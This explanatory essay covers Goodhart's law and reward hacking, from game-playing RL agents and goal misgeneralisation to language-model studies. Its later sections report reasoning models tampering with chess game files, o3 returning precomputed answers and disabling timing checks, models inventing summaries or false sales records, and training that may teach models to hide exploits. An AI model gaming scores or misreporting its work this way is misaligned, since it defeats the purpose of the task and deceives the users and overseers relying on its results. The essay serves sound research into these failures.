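Random error in a measure is enough to cause regressional Goodhart, because choosing the highest measurement tends to select a large error as well as a good result. Suppose players' results in a tournament depend equally on skill and luck, and both follow a bell curve. A player who performs 200 rating points above average is then likely to be only about 100 points better than average. Choosing that player still makes sense, but the result overstates how good the player is. An engine has the same problem when it picks the move with the highest of many uncertain estimates.

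In extremal Goodhart, maximising a measure leads to situations unlike the ones where people checked it. Maximising captured pieces is an example, since ordinary players rarely take everything and leave the king alone. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this kind as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because the change can be sudden.

Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A teacher who changes pupils' grades raises the measure without teaching them anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a program that learns to score answers and favours long ones because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting answers with high scores can then produce longer answers that are no better.

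In adversarial Goodhart, somebody with different aims exploits the measure. In a popular story, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. The programs that beat KataGo did something similar by steering games into positions its network misjudged.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether pushing a measure too far is useless or harmful depends on the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. If very large gaps are fairly common, maximising the measure can make the true result worse.

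### Three early cases

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that researchers trained to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They wanted it to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

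DeepMind (2020) treats the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, which is an extra reward for steps toward a goal. Shaping rewards can be safe if going backward loses as much reward as going forward gains. Suppose a boat gained 10 points whenever it passed a marker in the right direction and lost 10 whenever it passed one in the wrong direction. If it returned to where it started without completing a lap, it would have no net gain. In CoastRunners, however, the targets reappeared, so the boat could collect the same reward repeatedly.

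Tom Murphy's 2013 program played Nintendo games without a score that somebody had written for it. Murphy recorded himself playing a game briefly, and the program looked for values in the console's memory that tended to rise as he played. It then searched for sequences of button presses that made those values rise further. This worked quite well in some games. The program reliably finished the first level of Super Mario Bros. and cleared more levels of Bubble Bobble than Murphy had in his recording.

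In Tetris, Murphy wanted the program to fit falling pieces together and complete lines. Each piece it put down earned a few points, which probably counted as progress on the values it was tracking. The program stacked the pieces badly and never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused and never resumed. A person might also pause to put off losing, but would not usually consider that playing Tetris well.

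*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes, describes the third case, from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin. Students entered programs in a contest to get five in a row on an infinitely large board. The contest was supposed to reward good play, but what counted was winning matches. One student entered a neural network produced by artificial evolution, which repeatedly makes altered copies of networks and keeps the more successful ones. The network won many matches by starting with a move an enormous distance away. Its opponents expanded their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, so they forfeited.

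This last case is the hardest to call a failure. The board had no edge, so the distant move was legal, and the contest awarded the win to the program that was still running. An organiser who cared about reliable software might even have been pleased. As in the dispute over KataGo's early passes, the program won by the formal rule, but not in the way people had in mind. The same defence does not apply to the CoastRunners boat, which did not finish the race.

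These stories do not show how common reward hacking is, because Lehman and colleagues picked the 32 anecdotes from 90 that researchers had submitted because they were surprising. A 2022 experiment by Pan and colleagues, cited by Skalse and colleagues, provides better evidence. Pan's team built proxy rewards for nine settings, and maximising the proxy led to reward hacking in five. But the team built the proxies to study this problem, so the proportion could be quite different for rewards that designers write in good faith.

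### The right reward and the wrong goal

The boat scored highly on the measure its trainers had chosen. Goal misgeneralisation is a separate failure, in which the reward is correct but, when conditions change, the trained program competently pursues something else and scores badly on that reward.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent, the program that chooses the actions, starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It receives a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully.

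The agent sometimes collected the coin anyway, because the coin was in its path. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may only reflect the similar agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

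Reaching the end and reaching the coin always earned the same 10 points, so nothing in training distinguished the two goals. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went to the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar remedy. Agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere.

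In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward fits both seeking yellow things and seeking lines, so whether the agent learned the right goal depends on which one the designers wanted.

A third agent earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key made sense. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. A chess player who keeps capturing pieces when checkmate is available makes a similar mistake.

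The researchers also checked whether such agents were pursuing a goal at all, using Orseau's method of comparing an agent with a fixed mechanism. They tested it on invented paths on a small grid. The probability that a path came from an agent was above 99.9% when it led competently to the goal's old position, and about 7% for a program that got stuck when its starting point moved.

The CoinRun agent had a value network as well as a policy. Langosco and colleagues compared the value network's estimates for 950 images, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no detectable difference. They then let the agent pass through the end wall. The value network gave its highest estimates just before the wall, yet the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The policy had learned to keep moving right, even past the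 wall that the value network had learned to rate highly.

This resembles a chess network whose estimates are out of date because stalemate now counts as a win. The causes differ, because people changed only the reward in chess and only the coin's position in CoinRun.

The possible repairs differ too. A programmer can correct the stalemate test in Stockfish's search without retraining anything. The CoinRun agent had no search and no test for collecting the coin. Only the training program calculated the reward, so correcting the reward function after training would not affect the agent until someone retrained it. The same is true of Leela when it plays without search. When people say that such a program has a formal objective, they may mean the reward used to train it or the goal that best explains its behaviour, and in CoinRun these were different.

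### Why board games hide the problem

In chess, the result covers nearly everything the organisers want to know about a player's success. After checkmate, it doesn't matter how many pawns are left or where the losing king stands. A household robot's reward would have to cover much more than clean surfaces, because the robot could clean the kitchen by throwing the dishes away.

A chess engine also has very few ways to affect the world. It can only return a legal move, so it can't do anything else a player might do to avoid losing. Murphy's program could pause Tetris because its actions were the buttons on the controller, which included pause. The five-in-a-row program could only make moves on the board, but because the board was infinite, those moves could affect its opponents' computer memory. A language-model agent that can edit files or run commands has many more ways to affect the world.

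Estimates cause less trouble in board games because the true result is easy to obtain. AlphaZero's training and Stockfish's testing both rely on the results of finished games. In CoastRunners, a boat's points did not depend on its place in the race, so more training could not reveal that points were the wrong measure of success.

The exceptions in chess and Go mostly arise where one of these advantages is missing, as in teaching games, dead stones and KataGo's losses involving ring-shaped groups. The success of chess engines is therefore weak evidence that maximising a score will serve people's purposes elsewhere. The CoastRunners boat is also no evidence that Stockfish has the wrong objective in an ordinary game of chess.

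### Treating the reward as evidence

The usual remedy is to watch what goes wrong and change the reward. Lehman and colleagues describe how Krcah used artificial evolution to breed simulated creatures that could jump. He first measured the height of a creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures scored well by being tall and standing still. To rule this out, he measured how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Evolution then produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which fell over and swung their feet into the air. Changing the reward in this way can eventually work, but someone has to notice each failure and have time to correct it, and Wiener thought fast machines might not allow that time.

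Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a program should treat the reward it receives as evidence of what the designer wants, and not as the definition. The evidence is good only for the situations the designer had in mind. Their method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in training:

P(R′ given R) ∝ exp(β · J(π′))

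Here π′ is the policy that R′ produces in the training environment, J(π′) is how good that policy is by the true reward R, and β is how skilful the designer is at writing rewards. The program uses Bayes' rule to infer the probabilities of different true rewards from the R′ it received.

In their example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and forgets that there might be lava. Suppose each step costs 1 and the reward says nothing about lava, so a literal reading makes it worth 0. A reward that put lava at −10 or +10 would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot has no evidence for one value over another. It can now take a 4-step path with one square of lava or an 8-step path around it:

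| Path | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −14 | −4 | +6 |
| Around the lava | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that reads its reward literally crosses the lava. A robot that considers all three values equally likely and takes their average, −4, also crosses, so uncertainty alone is not enough to make it avoid the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the robot compare the worst cases, −14 for crossing and −8 for going around, and it goes around.

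On simulated maps with 5% lava, a robot using the method entered the lava less often than one that took the reward literally. The method also helped when the robot had only raw measurements and no lava detector. All the methods did worse when a program first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, because the program could mistake lava for the target. In a further test, the readings from two sensors that had always matched in training no longer did, much as points stopped tracking winning in CoastRunners. The cautious robot went to a target where both readings still matched.

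The same caution would help a chess engine that did not know whether it was playing an ordinary game or Armageddon as White. In the earlier table, choosing move B over move A loses 0.025 points in an ordinary game but gains 0.100 in Armageddon. Caution cannot help an engine that does not know whether its goal is to give checkmate or to be checkmated, because any move that helps with one goal hurts the other equally.

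Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid valuable things, such as a pot of gold, so they suggest using its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer. The method needs a list of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one. It also has to solve a planning problem to interpret the reward, which takes a lot of computation in complicated environments. Its simple model of human error may not fit the mistakes people make.

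Later methods use more evidence. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and then combines them, so no single reward has to work everywhere. The 2023 work on CoinRun included an agent, ACE, that kept learning in the changed levels without rewards. It went back for the coin where the standard agent stayed stuck at the wall. Seeing new levels without a score can therefore be enough to correct an agent's goal, at least in a simple game.

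*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a proxy reward and proves that, under stated conditions, maximising the repaired reward yields at least as much true reward as a chosen reference policy. The repaired reward is therefore not hackable under the looser definition in *Correlated Proxies*, though it may still be hackable under Skalse and colleagues' strict one. If the strong club player were the reference, this guarantee would rule out the chess program that captures everything and scores 0.50, but it would still allow a program that scores 0.66 when 0.95 is possible.

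## Systems that can be told the goal in words

A designer repairs a reward by adjusting a number until it matches what people want. A chess organiser can tell the players that a draw counts as a loss, and they will change how they play. Language models can also accept a goal stated in a sentence, and the best of them can work out the goal of a game that nobody has explained. If an ordinary engine's only problem is that nobody can tell it the goal, language models should not have that problem.

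### How people judge a game they have never played

Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, tested how much people can work out from a description of a game's rules. They made 121 variations on noughts and crosses by changing the board size, the number of pieces a player may place in a turn and which lines count. In some, the player who completes a line loses. More than 1,000 people took part.

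In one experiment, 238 people read the rules, looked at an empty board and estimated the chance of a draw, then the chance that the first player would win if there was no draw. Suppose someone expects a draw 20% of the time and thinks the first player will win three quarters of the other games. The first player's chance of winning, W, is then 0.6 and the chance of losing, L, is 0.2, so the expected result is W − L = 0.4. AlphaZero's network predicts the same quantity. For 78 of the games, the researchers could estimate the result of perfect play, which explained 62% of the variation in people's average estimates, even though the participants had not made a move.

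To explain these judgments, Collins and colleagues built a model called the Intuitive Gamer. It looks one move ahead and scores each move by how much it advances the player's own goal and blocks the opponent's. It then picks a move partly at random, using a standard formula that makes better moves more likely:

P(m) = exp(v(m)/t) / Σ exp(v(k)/t)

Here v(m) is the score of move m, t controls how random the choice is, and the sum covers every legal move k. If three moves score 2, 1 and 0 and t is 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The model evaluates a whole game by playing it against itself about six times and examining the results.

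| Model | Share of variation in people's estimates explained |
|---|---|
| Intuitive Gamer | 81% |
| A deeper search with a more sophisticated evaluation | 65% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 60% |
| Random moves | 47% |

People's answers were so noisy that no model could be expected to explain much more than 82%. The model fit worse when the researchers removed the goal from its scores. People therefore seem to turn a new winning rule into a rough evaluation function almost at once, which an engine with a corrected terminal value but an old network cannot do.

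Another 302 people played 40 of the games, plus ordinary noughts and crosses, once each. Over 9,892 moves, the Intuitive Gamer predicted their choices better than the deeper search or random play did, though it did less well on some games where completing a line loses. When a further 314 people watched recorded games and predicted the next move, their predictions in such games could be more spread out than the model's. A programmer can reverse the model's objective by changing a sign, but people who had read that completing a line loses were apparently less sure what the rule meant for a particular move.

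They also cared about things the rules did not mention. A separate group expected the most fun from a game on a 5×5 board where three in a row loses. During play, people offered 142 draws and refused 59. An exploratory analysis suggested that if a game was fun, they would sometimes refuse a draw even when it was worth slightly more than playing on, whereas an engine that compares expected scores would take it.

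All 121 games belong to a family that most people know from childhood, so the experiments are weak evidence of how people would cope with a completely unfamiliar game.

### Goals that people make up

*Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) studies where new goals come from. The researchers showed people a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys, asked them to invent a single-player game, and collected 98 games. Most of the games drew on common sense about objects. For example, people proposed throwing balls and stacking blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls.

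The researchers translated each game by hand into a short program with rules for play and a rule for scoring. For example, a program might give a point for every ball thrown from the rug that lands in the bin. They then wrote a second program that invents games. It rates a candidate game g by

f(g) = θ · φ(g)

where φ(g) is a list of 89 features of the game and θ is a list of weights. The researchers chose weights that separated the 98 human games from corrupted copies, then searched for varied games with high ratings.

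A hundred people compared the games without knowing which ones humans had made. Generated games that were similar in type to human-made ones did not differ significantly from them on any of seven measures, including fun and creativity. Generated games of new types were harder to understand and less fun. Their parts often made sense separately but did not form a coherent game. Even games of familiar types could have odd rules, such as one that multiplied the score by 0.4 for no apparent reason.

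Short programs captured most of what people had invented, which supports the view that having a goal could just mean having the right scoring rule. But a scoring rule doesn't explain why anyone would want the score. Davidson and colleagues mention Gareth Wild, a man who set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. A program could count the spaces he had used. He could have reached the maximum score in one night by driving from space to space, but he would presumably have felt that he had missed the point.

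### Language models under changed rules

Early language models could repeat a changed rule more easily than they could use it. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on familiar tasks with one condition changed. In the chess task, the models had to say whether a four-move opening was legal. The changed version swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops.

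White usually has a knight on g1, which can go to f3 on the first move. After the swap, the bishop is on g1 and the knight is on f1, so a knight can reach g3 in one move but not f3. A model that reasons from the stated position will reject the knight move to f3, while one that relies on remembered openings will accept it. To check that a model had understood the swap, the researchers also asked it where the knights and bishops started.

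Across 11 kinds of task, the models usually did better than chance under the altered conditions but consistently worse than under the normal ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures tied to the normal conditions. The chess test changed the starting position but not the goal, so it shows only that a model may fail to apply a stated change when it reasons.

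Understanding the goal also does not give a player the skill to reach it. In *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), 13 language models played more than 800 games of ordinary chess. None beat Maia, the engine trained to imitate amateurs, although the best of them, including OpenAI's o3, could identify pieces and list their legal moves almost perfectly. A few did worse than a player choosing random moves, mainly because they forfeited games when they failed to give a legal move in the required format.

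Unlike Stockfish, these models could explain what checkmate is and why players want it, but they were poor at achieving it. These results are from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

### Games that do not state their goal

A harder test is to give a system a game without telling it the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of such games, which the foundation built to measure how efficiently people and AI systems learn something new. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use at most a handful of keys, an undo button and clicks on individual cells. Nobody explains the controls or the objective. The games contain no words or numbers and avoid conventions such as green for "go". Each has at least six levels, and a level ends when the player reaches its winning condition.

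A program can sometimes find that condition without working out what it is looking for. In late 2025, *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley) described a program that systematically explored a preview of the games, keeping track of the states it had visited. With no training, it solved a median of 30 of 52 levels and easily beat the language models of the time. The foundation therefore scores players on how many actions they need compared with people, so that blind trial and error scores poorly.

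People can solve every game. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 9 July and 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. Scores then rose close to the maximum, though they depend on how much a model can remember between moves. Under the standard arrangement, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. With what the foundation calls a provider adapter, it also keeps its earlier reasoning. The table combines the foundation's figures with standard scores that Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported in December:

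| Model | Date listed, 2026 | Standard arrangement | Highest score listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 70.3% | 100% |

Memory probably accounts for some of the early failures too, because a player that forgets what it has tried will struggle to infer a goal, however well it reasons about each screen. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its reasoning and compress long histories. Under the official setup, no leading model had solved any level of that game after the first.

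The strongest evidence that newer models infer these goals is how few actions they need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. A program that simply tried everything would need far more. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

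In a separate test, Astra could also write and run code. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and compared its predictions with what happened. In effect, it built a small game engine for a goal it had discovered itself. In all the earlier examples of a changed goal, a person had to supply the new rules or set up the training.

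A model like this would be much more likely than Stockfish to notice that an opponent was trying to lose. But unlike many tasks, each of these games has a fixed winning condition, and players can tell they have met it because the level ends. A player who discovers that condition knows everything the designers wanted the player to do. The benchmark therefore cannot show what a model does when meeting the programmed condition would defeat the purpose of that condition.

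### Knowing what the user wants and doing something else

In a 2025 experiment, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous capabilities in AI systems, told reasoning models (language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) to beat a strong chess engine. Some interfered with the game instead of playing it. A chess engine such as Stockfish can only return a legal move, but an agent with access to a computer can also alter the files or software that record or run the game.

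The extra actions matter most when the opponent is strong. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of winning by legal play and a 50% chance of producing a recorded win by interfering. If its only objective is a recorded win, interfering is 500 times as likely to succeed. An engine with the same objective can only choose legal moves, so it would play the best one it could find and almost always lose.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives evidence from more ordinary work. METR, which tests what AI models can do, gave models programming and AI research tasks. In one, it asked o3 to write fast code. The model instead found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, returned it, and stopped the program from measuring the time properly.

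METR found reward hacking, meaning a high score obtained in a way that defeats its purpose, in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks. On a second set, the rate was about 30%, and on one task in that set o3 eventually did it in every run. o3 could see the whole scoring function in the second set. Those tasks may also have been harder, which would fit the chess example. METR warned that its checks had probably missed some cases.

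The CoastRunners boat had no information that its designers wanted it to finish the race. To test whether o3 was also unaware of what was wanted, METR asked it, after it had proposed the plan for the fast code, whether the plan followed the user's intention. It answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks it reliably answered that its exploit was what the user wanted, so misunderstanding may explain part of the behaviour, but not all of it.

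An answer given afterwards might not reflect anything the model considered while acting. However, METR also wrote a test for reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on o3's private reasoning from 2,752 of METR's earlier requests. OpenAI then gave METR the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 others picked at random. METR read the reasoning in the flagged cases and found that the model considered the exploits in much the same way as in its visible answers.

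In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) measured the behaviour more widely by building eight settings, five of which do not involve coding. In one, a model has to record confirmed sales and can reach its quota only by adding an invalid one, such as a colleague's sale. In another, the model has to summarise several articles, but one article's file is empty, and the model can pass a loose automatic check by inventing a summary.

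A third setting measures the model's priorities without asking about them. A customer-service model must give each customer a link for rating the conversation. If it omits the link for 30% of angry customers and 10% of friendly ones, its score for gaming the task is the difference, 20 percentage points. A model that omits it equally often for both groups would score 0.

All the leading models tested gamed the task at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Most of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

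The more informative comparison was between related models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. In four pairs of models, this training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%, so a model that had gamed 10% of tasks would game 13% to 27% afterwards. The average increase was 43% in settings without coding and 301%, or about fourfold, in settings with coding. Part of the increase comes from greater ability, because some models could not get far enough in the harder settings to exploit them before the training.

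Rewarding models for certain exploits during training can also lead to worse behaviour. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite research showing this, including a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. The effects Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues list include sabotaging code and deceiving users about the use of tools.

### Whether the instruction was ambiguous

One defence of the models in the chess experiment is that "win" does not rule out interference. A person who asks an AI system to beat an opponent that no human can beat, and gives it free use of a computer, may well be setting a puzzle. METR raises the same possibility about its own tasks, which a model might see as a game where finding an unusual solution is part of the challenge, especially if the tasks involve computer security.

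The defence is weak within chess because, on Suits's account, a checkmate reached by forbidden means is not a win. A model that can explain the rules of chess can explain this too. The only defence left is that the user was not really asking for a game of chess. That is possible in a laboratory, but it would be an odd reading of the same request from a chess player.

Ambiguity explains some of the newer results. In one setting, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tell the model that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer, and they count choosing it as gaming. A model could reasonably take that as a hint about what the researchers want. In another, the model must write code that passes a set of tests, one of which is wrong. Code that passes all of them follows the instruction literally, much as the program that beat KataGo on dead stones won under the rules in force.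 These were two of the three settings with the highest average rates of gaming. The third was the sales task, where it is much harder to believe that an employer wants a false record.

Ambiguity does not seem to be the whole explanation, because o3 cheated even when told not to. METR tried four additions to one task on which the model often cheated, and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about half to 85%, and METR thought the model could probably tell that the situation was contrived.

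Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had more success. They substantially reduced gaming by telling a model not to exploit a specific feature of its surroundings, and also by letting it give up on a task it could not complete, though neither method eliminated gaming. Their result may differ from METR's because the models and tasks were different, or because a specific prohibition works better than a general one. The second explanation would make verbal instructions less useful, because somebody would have to foresee and forbid each exploit, just as designers of reward functions have to correct one mistake after another.

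### Representing a purpose and being guided by it

Given these results, we need to distinguish representing a purpose from being guided by it, though the two usually go together in people. A system represents a purpose if it can use that purpose to answer questions, such as whether a plan fits it. The purpose guides the system if changing the purpose, but not the scoring, would change what the system does.

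Stockfish neither represents the purpose of a game nor is guided by it, since telling it that a draw now counts as a loss has no effect. o3 represented the purpose correctly when it said that its plan went against the user's intention. But when METR added instructions that made the purpose more explicit and left the scoring the same, o3's behaviour barely changed, so the purpose gave it very little guidance on that task. An observer using Dennett's test would predict its actions better by assuming that it wanted a high score.

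A task's purpose can partly guide a model. The specific prohibitions changed what the models did in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' settings, which could not have happened if the models had ignored the purpose completely. METR also detected no cheating in more than 99% of o3's runs on its first set of tasks. But in many of those runs the model may have had no easy exploit, in which case doing the task properly was the best way to score highly. We cannot tell from such runs whether the purpose or the score guided the model, just as we could not tell from CoinRun's training levels whether an agent had learned to reach the coin or the wall.

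People can also understand a purpose without following it. A chess professional who takes a bribe to lose knows what the organisers want. METR paid its human testers more for better scores, so they also had a reason to cheat, yet it knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR saw on rare occasions. They may also have worried about their reputation or future work. The comparison suggests that the purpose guided people more than it guided o3, but it doesn't show that people would behave as well if cheating were as easy for them and they were anonymous.

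More time to reason does not reliably close the gap. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that six models all gamed their tasks somewhat more often at a high reasoning setting than at a low one, although for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. If cheating were a hasty reaction, they should have done it less. The pattern is less clear for the two Claude models, whose rates with no reasoning at all were as high as at the high setting or higher.

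METR's explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward, which sometimes includes exploits. Its tests resemble the environments where models train for high scores more than those where they learn to follow instructions. This would explain how a model can describe the user's wishes accurately and still act against them. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests. Its behaviour resembled that of the CoinRun agent, which kept running right after the coin had moved. On one programming task, models often tried to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking but admitted that it was unclear whether they were cheating.

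Even a model that can say what its users want needs a correct scoring function in training. METR suggests using a second model, which also knows what the user wants, to find flaws in the scoring function, and then correcting the function so that exploiting them no longer raises the score. The training program could instead penalise any cheating the second model catches, but METR warns that this would reward exploits the second model misses and may teach the first to hide them.
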